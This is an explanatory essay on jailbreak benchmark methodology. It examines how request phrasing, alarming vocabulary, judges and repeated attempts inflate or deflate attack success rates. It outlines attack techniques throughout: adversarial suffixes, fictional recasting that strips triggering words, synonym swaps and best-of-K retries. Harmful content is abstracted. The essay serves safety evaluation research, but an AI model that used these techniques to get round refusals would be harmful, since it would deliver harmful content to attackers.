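# How the style of benchmark prompts inflates jailbreak success rates, and how to separate it from attack strength

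## What a jailbreak benchmark measures and where style enters

A jailbreak benchmark is a set of harmful requests and a rule for grading the answers. Researchers send the requests to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and count how many it answers when it should refuse. The resulting percentage is the attack success rate (ASR). People cite it as evidence that one model is safer than another, that a defence works, or that a new attack beats an older one.

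Many of the requests open with a phrase such as "create a list of", which sets the form of the answer and has little to do with the harm. Such a phrase can make a model more likely to comply. When it does, part of the ASR reflects how the benchmark's writers phrased the requests.

### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and nothing in that stage trains it to refuse requests. Developers then adjust it with methods that *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) groups under the name "alignment". Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests with good answers, and preference optimization pushes it towards the kind of answer raters preferred. Refusal training is the part of alignment that deals with harmful requests. It often leaves the model with what *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls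 a refusal mechanism, meaning that the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out.

A model's refusals are sensitive to wording. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave Meta's Llama 2 model 250 harmless questions that shared vocabulary with harmful ones. The model fully refused 38% of them when run with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), including one about where to buy a can of coke. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to oversensitivity to particular words and phrases. Wording might plausibly also make a model more likely to answer a harmful request.

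A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to answer a request that it would normally refuse. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers test one. They start with a set of forbidden requests, called base prompts. They apply an attack transformation to each, which is a change meant to get past the refusal, such as adding a sentence or translating the request into another language. They then send the changed prompts to the model, and a judge decides whether each answer counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for stock refusal phrases, or a second language model with grading instructions.

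Take *n* base prompts *P*₁ to *P*ₙ, a model *M*, an attack transformation τ, and a judge *J* that returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(M(\tau(P_i)),\,P_i\big)$$

The judge checks the answer against the base prompt, because the attacker wants what the base prompt asked for. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, also allow τ to be the identity transformation, which leaves the prompt unchanged and gives a baseline ASR. They add that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the figure is the share of goals the attacker reached, so ten tries at one base prompt still count once.

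### Seven benchmarks

Seven collections supply most of the evidence on style:

- AdvBench comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Zou, Wang and colleagues, and holds about 500 harmful behaviours in the form of instructions.
- HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 behaviours, of which 200 "standard" ones are self-contained text requests.
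- SORRY-Bench has ten instructions for each of 44 categories of harm, 440 in all.
- XSTest sets 200 unsafe questions against its 250 safe ones, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the unsafe ones are no comprehensive safety test.
- MaliciousInstruct, as Xie and colleagues summarise it, consists of 100 requests in ten categories, which a jailbroken ChatGPT generated.
- StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues, combines 313 forbidden prompts with a judge that grades how useful the answer would be to an attacker.
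- MedSafetyBench, by Han, Kumar and colleagues (2024), contains 1,800 medical requests that violate the American Medical Association's nine Principles of Medical Ethics.

Benchmarks differ in phrasing as well as in subject. Every AdvBench prompt is an imperative. Xie and colleagues noticed this and wrote all of SORRY-Bench's base prompts as imperatives too, because users often phrase requests that way. They tested other phrasings separately. XSTest has only single-sentence questions.

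Scores vary a good deal from one benchmark to another. In a comparison that Xie and colleagues compiled, one version of GPT-3.5 complied with 10.68% of SORRY-Bench prompts and Llama-2-70b-chat with 12.27%, while their HarmBench figures were 33.0% and 2.8%. Phrasing may contribute to these differences, but the percentages alone can't show whether it does, because the benchmarks also differed in settings, judges and subjects. Xie and colleagues caution against comparing across benchmarks at all.

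### Style pattern, malicious intent and ASR inflation

*When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni et al., 2025) divides a prompt into a style pattern and the thing the user wants. In one of its harmless examples, "Create a list to explain the role of analytics in marketing", the style pattern is "create a list to". In a benchmark prompt, the thing the user wants is harmful and is called the malicious intent. A style pattern can also come at the end ("by creating a list"), and it can call for a poem, a news story or a legal document instead of a list.

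The division yields a simple measure:

$$\text{ASR inflation} = \mathrm{ASR}(\text{original prompts}) - \mathrm{ASR}(\text{intents alone})$$

Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts. A model receives each one twice, once as written and once with the style pattern cut away, and the same judge grades both answers. The invented results are:

| | Intent alone: harmful answer | Intent alone: no harmful answer | Total |
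|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt: harmful answer | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Original prompt: no harmful answer | 3 | 67 | 70 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

ASR is 30% on the original prompts and 18% on the intents alone, so ASR inflation is 12 percentage points. This is the net of 15 prompts that succeeded only in their original form and 3 that succeeded only as intents. A model with more prompts in the second group than the first would show negative inflation. Xiao and colleagues found positive inflation in 32 of the 36 models they tested.

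The word "inflation" implies that the lower number is the true one, which is debatable. Xiao and colleagues hold that reported ASRs misstate how models treat the core intent. But if real users do write in imperatives and ask for lists, the 30% is a fair estimate of the success rate those users would get. That figure becomes misleading when someone reads it as a measure of something else, such as the model's response to the harm itself or the strength of an attack.

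### Three routes from style to a higher rate

Style can raise a measured ASR by making the model comply more often. In this case, the model refuses a plain request but gives a harmful answer to a styled version that asks for the same harm, and the judge grades both responses correctly. Of the ways style can raise ASR, this effect matters most for safety because the extra harmful answers are real.

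It can also change the judge's verdict. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases will pass a vague poem that skirts the subject, because poems seldom contain "I'm sorry, I cannot". Length matters as well: Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens (word fragments) a model was allowed to generate could by itself move ASR by up to 30% under judges of this type. Requests for lists, essays and code naturally produce answers of different lengths. Judges that read for content have weak points of their own. Souly and colleagues score an answer as

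$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. An itemised answer could well earn a higher mark for specificity than a paragraph with the same content. How often judges err is a separate matter, but any error that depends on the form of the answer will look like an effect of style.

The remaining possibility is that the rewording changes what the prompt requests. Xiao and colleagues used a model to extract the intents and told it to use only words from the original, but their published examples still lose content. One HarmBench prompt specified that the user had no specialised equipment, and the extracted intent dropped that condition. An AdvBench prompt asked for a script to attack software, and the extracted phrase named only the attack. The script is arguably the harm in that prompt,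 so removing "write a script" changes the content of the request.

Cutting too much can also remove the request itself. If the marketing example is trimmed to "analytics in marketing", a model might reply with a definition or ask what the user wants. With a harmful topic, the judge would record a failed attack even though the model had not refused. A plain request avoids this because it is a full sentence that asks for the same content with no added style, such as "Explain the role of analytics in marketing."

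ASR inflation is the difference between two measured rates, and all three routes can contribute to it. A 12-point difference could come entirely from greater compliance or entirely from careless cutting.

### Attack strength

Attack strength is the rise in ASR that an attack transformation causes on the same requests, with style, judge and number of attempts held fixed. For a given style *s*,

$$\text{attack strength}_s = \mathrm{ASR}_s(\text{with attack}) - \mathrm{ASR}_s(\text{without attack})$$

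An ASR of 70% on styled, attacked prompts is a very poor measure of this quantity. The attack added 10 points if the model answered 60% of the prompts without it, but 65 points if the model answered only 5%. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an evaluation with high baseline ASRs, between 31% and 52% depending on the model, partly because many of its 160 base prompts were not really harmful. An attack could add at most 48 points to the ASR of the model at 52%.

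Style complicates the subtraction. Continue the invented example, and let an attack reach 70% on the original prompts and 45% on the intents alone:

| Prompts | ASR without attack | ASR with attack | Attack strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intents alone | 18% | 45% | 27 points |
| Original, styled | 30% | 70% | 40 points |

In this example, style and attack reinforce each other, so the same attack adds 27 or 40 points depending on how the requests are phrased. The total increase from 18% to 70% is 52 points, and there is no unique way to divide it between the two. If the style is added first, style accounts for 12 points and the attack for 40; if the attack is added first, style accounts for 25 and the attack for 27. Anyone who reports an attack's strength therefore has to specify the style of the requests used to measure it.

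Zou and colleagues reported the unattacked rate alongside the attacked ones. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of 388 unmodified AdvBench-type instructions and with 47.4% after the researchers appended a computer-generated string, a rise of 45.6 points for requests in that imperative style. Phrasing still seemed to matter under attack. One of the researchers took the requests on which the attack had failed against GPT-3.5, spent at most 30 seconds rewording each, and got the model to comply with nearly all of them, often just by swapping one stock opening phrase for another. This exercise was informal, and the researchers didn't test the reworded requests without the attack string, so it can't show how much the new phrasing would have achieved alone.

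### More attempts

The same experiment had a higher figure for GPT-3.5, 86.6%, which counted a request as a success if any of several attack strings worked on it. Scoring rules of this kind are called best-of-*K*, where *K* is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each attempt has a *p* = 0.01 chance of success and the attacker makes *K* = 90 attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 60%, compared with 1% for a single attempt, though no individual attempt is more effective. Real attempts are often not independent, since many attacks use one failure to plan the next try, and *p* varies from request to request.

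Extra attempts can also magnify a style effect. If a style pattern raises *p* from 0.01 to 0.02, ASR inflation with one attempt is one percentage point, which most studies would be too small to detect. With 90 attempts, the two rates are about 60% and 84%, and inflation is 24 points.

### Comparing models and comparing attacks

Researchers use ASR for two kinds of comparison, and style affects them differently. To compare models, they keep the prompts, attack, judge and number of attempts the same and change only the model. Style can change the models' ranking if it raises ASR more for some models than for others. Suppose model A scores 30% on the original prompts and 18% on the intents alone, while model B scores 25% and 24%. Model B looks safer than A on the original prompts but less safe once the style is removed.

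To compare attacks, researchers keep the model and the base prompts fixed and change the transformation. The attacks then start from the same baseline, so whatever style contributed to that baseline cannot favour any of them. But an attack can also change the prompt's style. One that appends a string leaves "create a list of" in place, while one that recasts the request as a story replaces the original style with its own. A fair measure of the story attack needs a control that is also a story but lacks the rest of the attack. If the story is the whole attack, no such control exists, and holding style fixed would put the attack's strength at zero by definition, however many harmful answers it produced. For these attacks, researchers should report the combined effect of style and attack strength and label it as combined.

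## Removing style from existing benchmark prompts

In a 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) paper, Xiao and colleagues measured ASR inflation on all seven benchmarks. They applied no attack transformation, so they measured the baseline from which attacks start.

### Making the pairs

Xiao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce a version of each prompt without style. They instructed it not to answer the request, but to return the key content as "a simplified phrase or fragment" using only words from the prompt, and gave it five worked examples. In one, a question about how to plagiarise academic work without getting caught, and then use it for professional gain, became "Plagiarize academic work." The researchers treated everything GPT-4o left out as the style pattern.

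The ban on new words was meant to prevent paraphrasing. Without it, the model could have replaced an alarming word with a mild one, and any change in ASR might have come from that replacement. But the ban did not limit deletions.

Xiao and colleagues checked the output with an entailment model, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another. They also read 100 random pairs by hand and report that this confirmed the quality of the pairs. They dropped the roughly 4% of prompts from which GPT-4o had removed nothing, which left 2,134 pairs. StrongREJECT shrank the most, from 313 prompts to 260. AdvBench and MedSafetyBench supplied 45% of the final pairs.

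### Results on 36 models

GPT-4o also judged the answers, and 32 of the 36 models had a higher ASR on the original prompts than on the extracted phrases. A paired t-test comparing the two sets of rates gave p = 0.0002, which means chance alone would rarely produce such a consistent gap. An earlier version of the paper reported inflation in 28 of 32 models, so the four models added later all seem to show it too.

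The 36 models came from seven families. Among the five families in the earlier version, inflation was highest in Mistral's models, followed by OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI) and Alibaba's Qwen. It was lower, and sometimes negative, in Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama.

All seven benchmarks inflated jailbreak success rates. SORRY-Bench and MedSafetyBench did so for the most models, 34 of 36 each. On average, models gave harmful answers to only 3% of XSTest's original questions, so its average inflation can't have been more than 3 points.

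A count of models doesn't show how large the effect was, because a model with 0.1 points of inflation counts the same as one with 20. Xiao and colleagues plot each model's inflation in charts without listing the values. The p-value allows a rough estimate, assuming that the test treated each model as one observation. If *d* is the average inflation over the 36 models and *s* is its standard deviation (how widely the models differ), the test statistic is

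$$t = \frac{d}{s/\sqrt{36}}$$

A p-value of 0.0002 corresponds to a *t* of about 4.2, so the average inflation was about 0.7 times its standard deviation. The text of the paper gives that standard deviation only for XSTest, where it was 3.9 points, the lowest of the seven benchmarks. On the full set of prompts, a standard deviation of 4 points would mean an average inflation of about 3 points, and a standard deviation of 10 would mean about 7. An average of several points is therefore plausible, but an average of 30 would require a standard deviation above 40, which is hard to believe.

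The p-value also depends on the 36 models being independent observations. They aren't fully independent, because many are different sizes or successive versions of the same model. More importantly, all of them received the same 2,134 pairs, so any flaw in the pairs that lowered ASR on the phrases would show up in nearly every model and look like a consistent effect of style.

### Agreement between judges

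Since GPT-4o judged every answer, a quirk in its judging might have produced the pattern. Xiao and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with two models built to flag unsafe text, Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. The trends in inflation closely matched the first set. To measure how far the judges agreed, they used Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

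Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one labels an answer harmful. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.767 with Llama Guard and 0.858 with Qwen3Guard.

These values are high but still allow many disagreements. If each judge ruled 20% of the answers harmful, the two kappas would mean conflicting verdicts on about 7.5% and 4.5% of answers, both larger than an inflation of 3 points. Disagreements have little effect on the comparison if they fall equally on the styled and stripped versions, and the similar trends under all three judges suggest that they mostly did. A bias peculiar to GPT-4o is therefore an unlikely explanation. But changing the judge can't fix a pair whose two versions ask for different things, because every judge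 receives answers to the same faulty phrase.

### What else the extraction removed

Xiao and colleagues print one representative pair from each benchmark. The table gives them in outline, with letters in place of the harmful content.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original prompt | Extracted phrase | Lost besides style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 514 | Write a script that can do X | Do X | The script |
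| HarmBench | 198 | Give detailed instructions for making X from common materials without special tools | Make X from materials | The condition about tools |
| SORRY-Bench | 417 | Write me the most Y thing to say to Z that could still pass as a joke | Most Y thing to say to Z as a joke | The verb that made it a request |
| XSTest | 200 | How can I do X? | Do X | The question |
| MaliciousInstruct | 99 | How to use X to achieve A and B? | Use X to achieve B | The question and one of the two aims |
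| StrongREJECT | 260 | Can you explain how to write X? | Write X | The request for an explanation |
| MedSafetyBench | 446 | Create a protocol for testing X on patients with condition Y without Z | Test X on patients without Z | The protocol and the patients' condition |

In the StrongREJECT pair, the original asks how to write something, while the phrase asks for the thing itself, which is arguably more harmful. In the XSTest pair, a question becomes an order to do something in the physical world. Most people would guess what the user meant, but a model could reasonably reply that it has no body. The words "how can I" are hardly a style pattern in the sense that "create a list of" is, because they indicate that the user wants information.

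If these pairs are as representative as Xiao and colleagues say, losses of this kind are common in the other 2,127. The instructions to GPT-4o encouraged such losses, because two of the worked examples left out conditions and details. The one about plagiarism dropped both "without getting caught" and the professional gain, and another dropped a request for realistic financial and legal terms.

The extraction works much better when the prompt contains a verb that can stand alone as a request once the style is removed. In the marketing example, "Write an article that explains the role of analytics in marketing" becomes "Explain the role of analytics in marketing", losing only the request for an article.

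### How a faulty pair changes the result

Suppose that researchers had a third version of every prompt, a plain request. The measured inflation would then split into two parts:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{original}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{phrase}} = (\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{original}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{plain}}) + (\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{plain}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{phrase}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of style, and the second is the effect of cutting the prompt badly, which can be positive or negative. The invented model from earlier had an ASR of 30% on the original prompts and 18% on the phrases. If it scored 26% on plain requests, style would account for 4 of the 12 points and bad cutting for the other 8. Another model might score 30% on the originals, 20% on plain requests and 27% on the phrases. Its measured inflation would be only 3 points, even though style added 10, because the phrases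 drew more harmful answers than the plain requests did.

Several findings suggest that cutting a prompt badly could create inflation, because a clipped phrase is often blunter than the original and bluntness can provoke refusals. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 52.6% of a set of requests when they were worded indirectly and 1.9% when they were worded bluntly, counting a request as answered if any of eight attempts got through. Alarming words might have a similar effect. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that models comply far more often once such words are removed, so a phrase that keeps them but loses the milder words around them could well be refused more often.

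ASR can also fall without any extra refusals. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five models 370 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench in several wordings. When they recast the requests as indirect or hypothetical questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 71.4% to 61.6%, yet its rate of harmful answers also fell, from 14.9% to 7.3%. It presumably gave more answers that were harmless or too vague to be useful. A fragment that leaves the user's wishes unclear might have the same effect, and the subtraction would then include that drop in harmful answers in the effect of style. Recording refusals separately from harmless answers could show which of the two accounted for a drop in ASR.

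Stripping style could also make the style effect look smaller than it is. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a higher ASR for incomplete prompts than for fully formed questions on every model tested. The comparison is loose, because those prompts break off in a way that invites the model to continue, and most of GPT-4o's phrases don't. Still, if some fragments weaken refusal, they raise ASR for the stripped prompts and hide part of the style effect. Dropping a condition from the prompt may also raise ASR. "Make X" is easier to satisfy than "make X without special tools", and if the judge grades the answer against the shorter phrase, a general answer will pass.

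The wording that remains after extraction can matter more than the topic. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) divided harmful requests derived from HarmBench into a topic, a requested operation such as "explain how to produce", and a modifier such as "step by step". They then replaced the topic or the operation with something neutral, or deleted the modifier, and recorded whether the model called a web-retrieval tool. Across seven models, neutralising the operation changed the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the modifier. The effect of the operation was 40 points in one model and 6 points in the opposite direction in another. These numbers don't carry over to ASR, because calling a tool is a different outcome from giving a harmful answer, but they are a reason not to assume that dropping "explain how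 to" leaves a model's behaviour unchanged.

Xiao and colleagues found that prompts with longer style patterns showed more inflation, with a correlation of 0.129. They take this to mean that longer styles are better at getting past refusals. But the style pattern is defined as whatever GPT-4o removed, so a longer pattern also means that more text was cut, with more chance of losing content. That loss could also explain the correlation, which in either case accounts for under 2% of the variation between prompts.

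### What the entailment check can catch

An entailment model can catch gross errors in the extracted phrase. It predicts whether a hypothesis is true given a premise (entailment), false (contradiction) or undetermined (neutral), as *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) defines the task. If the prompt is the premise and the extracted phrase is the hypothesis, the model should label a phrase about the wrong subject as neutral and one that reverses the prompt's meaning as a contradiction.

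The entailment check can't detect a lost condition. Anyone who repairs a tyre without special tools has repaired a tyre, so the longer description entails the shorter one and the pair passes. Most of the losses in the table are of this kind. Running the check in reverse, with the shorter phrase as the premise, would flag them, because "repair a tyre" doesn't entail "repair a tyre without special tools". But "repair a tyre" doesn't entail "create a list of ways to repair a tyre" either. The reversed check would therefore reject good pairs along with bad ones, because entailment doesn't distinguish a missing condition from a missing request for a list.

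The model may not do even the forward check reliably. Requests and fragments are neither true nor false, so they fit the entailment task poorly. Entailment models also tend to rely on shared words. A model that does this will conclude that "the editor thanked the author" entails "the author thanked the editor", because the two sentences contain the same words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) tests for this weakness with pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The extracted phrases have the same property, because GPT-4o was instructed to use only words from the prompt. The problem shrinks with model size and training time, according to *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022), but Xiao and colleagues used nli-deberta-v3-base, a small model by current standards.

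That leaves the 100 pairs they read by hand. If they had found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 3%, by the usual rule of thumb. But that rate depends on what they counted as an error. The pairs in the table evidently met their standard, which suggests that they checked whether the phrase captured the gist of the prompt rather than whether the two requests were equivalent, which is a stricter test.

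### A plain request as the control

A harmless prompt in the benchmarks' style might be "Write an article on how to repair a bicycle tyre with household materials, without special tools." GPT-4o's instructions would probably reduce it to "Repair bicycle tyre with household materials." A plain request would be "Explain how to repair a bicycle tyre with household materials and no special tools." This keeps the condition about tools and makes clear that the user wants an explanation. If ASR were still higher on a harmful prompt written in the first form than on its plain equivalent, the article format would be a much more convincing cause.

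Plain requests take more work to write, because someone has to decide which parts of the prompt are content. For example, the plain request for the AdvBench pair should probably still ask for the script. Some prompts may not divide cleanly. Nawal and colleagues could separate only 147 of their 296 requests into the three parts they wanted; most of the rest asked for copyrighted text or depended on a supplied context. Their scheme is more demanding than a split into style and intent, but their result suggests that the same procedure shouldn't be forced on every prompt.

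Writing new sentences can also soften the request, which is the risk Xiao and colleagues wanted to avoid. Zhou and colleagues had a judge rate whether each rewording preserved the original intent. When they excluded the rewordings that failed, their results barely changed: the share of requests for which Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a harmful answer to at least one wording fell from 27.8% to 25.9%. The same check on the 2,134 pairs would show how many of the phrases are still equivalent to their prompts.

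Even a careful plain request has some style, because "explain" is also an instruction about form. The result is therefore always a difference between two particular wordings. Testing two or three plain versions of each prompt would show how much the result depends on the plain wording chosen. In a separate experiment, Xiao and colleagues avoid part of the extraction problem by adding styles to 50 intents they curated by hand.

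### Newer models

The earlier version of the paper names 32 of the models. All are open-weight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and the newest date from March 2025. The ICLR version added four models and two model families. The evidence therefore comes mostly from small and mid-sized open models, and the study predates the models that lead the field at the end of 2026.

Xiao and colleagues found no significant correlation between inflation and either model size or release date, and took this as a sign that the effect persists across model generations. But with 36 models, a correlation is significant at the usual 5% level only if its magnitude is at least about 0.33, so the test could have missed a moderate decline over time.

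No one appears to have repeated the subtraction on models from 2026. The nearest later test is the one by Zhou and colleagues, published in August 2026, although its five models are older than that. They sent each of the 370 requests in its original form and in four rewordings: a paraphrase made by machine-translating the request out of English and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. Three of the five versions are in English, with these shares of harmful answers:

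| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.3% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 13.8% | 6.8% |

No rewording raised the rate in all five models. Of the 20 comparisons with the original (four rewordings on five models), six were statistically significant, and only one of those was an increase, for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese. Zhou and colleagues note that their tests could detect only fairly lopsided effects. Indirect questions lowered the rate in three of the five models, the reverse of what happened with Gemma-4-31B, so the effect of bluntness seems to vary with the model and the requests.

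The averages also hide many changes in both directions. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests got a harmful answer only when reworded. Random variation between runs doesn't explain this, because when Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to two of the models, no additional requests succeeded.

The paraphrase column matters most for the subtraction study. Back-translation isn't meant to remove style, and a request for a list would normally remain one afterwards. Yet the original wording had the higher rate in four of the five models, by as much as 5.1 points for DeepSeek-V3. That gap is comparable to the several points of inflation that the p-value implies for the 36 models. To attribute such a gap to style, a study would need a second control, a paraphrase that changes the words but keeps the style pattern.

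## Removing alarming words from the same benchmarks

Xiao and colleagues stripped style from benchmark prompts but mostly left the words that name the harm. Those words can also bias ASR, usually downwards, by making models more likely to refuse. In *Intent Laundering* (February 2026, later expanded to cover ten models), Shahriar Golchin and Marc Wetter argue that AdvBench and HarmBench contain so much alarming language that models look safer on them than they are.

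Golchin and Wetter call this language "triggering cues", meaning words or phrases with overtly negative or sensitive associations, which tend to provoke a refusal. Some, such as "steal", are alarming almost anywhere, while others are alarming only in a harmful request. For example, "without getting caught" is harmless in the rules of hide-and-seek.

### Repeated words and repeated prompts

Golchin and Wetter listed the 40 most frequent single words, word pairs and three-word phrases in the two benchmarks combined. Words for crimes were prominent among the single words and appeared in stock phrases such as "commit identity theft". Before counting, they removed common instruction words, including "write", "create" and "provide", so the lists can't show whether triggering cues are more common than style patterns.

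They also had no sample of real malicious requests to compare with. *The AI Safety Illusion*, their own summary of the work, states that even minimally capable attackers rarely use such overt language, but it gives no data for this. The claim may be true of attackers who have already been refused a few times, but it is less obvious for someone typing a first request.

The evidence on duplication is firmer. Golchin and Wetter used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the similarity of each pair of lists, with identical prompts scoring 1. Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts had a near-identical partner at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% had one at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with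 16% of its prompts having a partner at 0.85, compared with 3.5% in a maths sample of the same size.

Some of this similarity probably comes from shared openings such as "write a tutorial on how to", but the topics repeat as well. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reports that 24 AdvBench prompts contain the word "bomb". The benchmark's construction helps explain the repetition. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues describe writing 50 harmful instructions by hand, showing an uncensored language model five at a time, and asking it for ten more.

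Golchin and Wetter say that duplication makes models look safer. This is true only if models refuse the repeated prompts more often than the others. They could have tested this by comparing ASR on all 520 prompts with ASR on the 207 left after removing duplicates, but they report only the second figure.

Duplication certainly makes a benchmark less precise. The standard error of an ASR of *p* on *n* independent prompts is

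$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an ASR of 10%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points with 520 prompts and 2.1 with 207. If AdvBench's prompts carry only as much information as 207 independent ones, the 95% margin of error grows from 2.6 points to 4.1. This makes it harder to detect an effect of a few points, such as the ASR inflation in the 36-model study, which kept nearly all of AdvBench's prompts.

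### One rewrite, ten models

To test what the cues do, Golchin and Wetter had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rewrite each prompt, guided by eight worked examples. Each rewrite both replaced alarming words with neutral or descriptive ones and moved the request into an invented setting, such as the world of a game. It was supposed to keep the harmful aim but imply it instead of stating it. They sent the original and rewritten prompts to ten models and had GPT-5.1 judge the answers.

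| Benchmark | Prompts used | Mean ASR, original | Mean ASR, rewritten | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% | 83.68 points |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% | 68.55 points |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% | 84.52 points |

StrongREJECT is a useful addition because Golchin and Wetter developed the method on the other two benchmarks. They left out the 25 StrongREJECT prompts that came from AdvBench and replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.

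ASR rose for every model on every benchmark. The smallest rise was 44 points, for xAI's Grok 4 on HarmBench. The models' ranking also changed. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 0.5% of the original HarmBench prompts, which tied for the lowest rate of the ten models. On the rewritten prompts it had the highest rate, at 89%. Grok 4 had by far the highest rate on the original prompts, at 36%, but was in the middle of the group on the rewritten ones, at 80%.

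Golchin and Wetter ran the models with little or no reasoning because they judged that the task didn't need it. They set Gemini 3 Pro to low reasoning effort, turned reasoning off for Gemini 2.5 Flash and used a non-reasoning version of Grok 4. But reasoning might well help a model recognise a harmful aim that a request only implies, so the results may overstate how often the same models would comply at higher reasoning settings.

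### Words and setting changed together

Golchin and Wetter conclude that triggering cues, more than malicious intent, drive refusals on these benchmarks. To show that, they would need to change the words while holding the setting fixed. They didn't test the two components separately, so on AdvBench only two of the four combinations have a result:

| | Real setting | Invented setting |
|---|---|---|
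| Alarming words | 3.86% | not tested |
| Neutral words | not tested | 87.54% |

If the bottom-left figure were close to 87%, the neutral words would explain nearly all of the rise. If it were 10%, most of the rise would come from the setting, or from the combination of the setting and the neutral words. A fictional setting can disguise a request regardless of its wording, because a model may treat the request as creative writing.

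The rewrites change more than the alarming words. Several of the worked examples expand a one-sentence request into a long paragraph, and some specify what the answer should cover. A more detailed request tends to get a more detailed answer, which a judge may rate as more harmful. The rewrite is therefore an attack transformation that also changes the prompt's style, and the rise of about 84 points on AdvBench reflects all of these changes together.

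### Different scoring for the two versions

For an original prompt, the judge saw only the model's answer and rated its harm on a five-point scale. For a rewritten prompt, the judge used the same scale but also received a description of the original harmful aim. It was instructed to consider whether someone could adapt fictional or abstract content for real misuse, which matters far more for an answer about a game than for a direct one. The answer then had to pass a separate rating for practicality.

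The practicality test barely affected the results. On AdvBench, it reduced the mean success rate from 88.16% to 87.54%, because the judge considered over 99% of the unsafe answers practical.

These differences are unlikely to explain most of the rise. A plain refusal counts as safe under either set of rules, and refusals presumably account for most of the low ASR on the original prompts. The number of harmful answers to the rewritten prompts remains uncertain, because the same model that wrote the rewrites also judged the answers.

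Golchin and Wetter checked that judge against three human experts on 100 randomly chosen responses. The judge agreed with the experts' majority verdict on safety 90% of the time (95% confidence interval 83% to 95%) and on practicality 94% of the time. Pairs of experts agreed less often, 82% of the time on safety and 77% on practicality. Golchin and Wetter take this as evidence that the judge is a reliable substitute for experts.

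The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because a majority verdict evens out differences between individual experts, so a judge can easily match it more often than one expert matches another. Golchin and Wetter also note that one class dominated the sample, which makes high agreement easier to reach. Suppose the judge and the experts each called 88% of the answers unsafe, about the AdvBench average after rewriting. They would agree on 79% by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.53. In the 36-model study, GPT-4o agreed with the other two judges more closely than that.

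Even so, judge errors at this rate couldn't explain the whole rise in ASR. If all ten disagreements were harmless answers that the judge had called unsafe, correcting them would lower ASR by about ten points, and most of the rise would remain. The human check supports the claim that the rewrites drew many harmful answers. It is much weaker evidence about the difference between original and rewritten prompts, because Golchin and Wetter don't report agreement separately for the two, and the experts rated the answers but didn't check whether each rewrite still asked for the same thing.

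### Changing only the words

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, came much closer to isolating the effect of vocabulary. They tested eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters on harmful prompts that each model refused. In each prompt, they found the word that pushed the model's internal state most strongly towards refusal and replaced it with a synonym that had no harmful associations. They left the rest of the prompt unchanged and added no invented setting.

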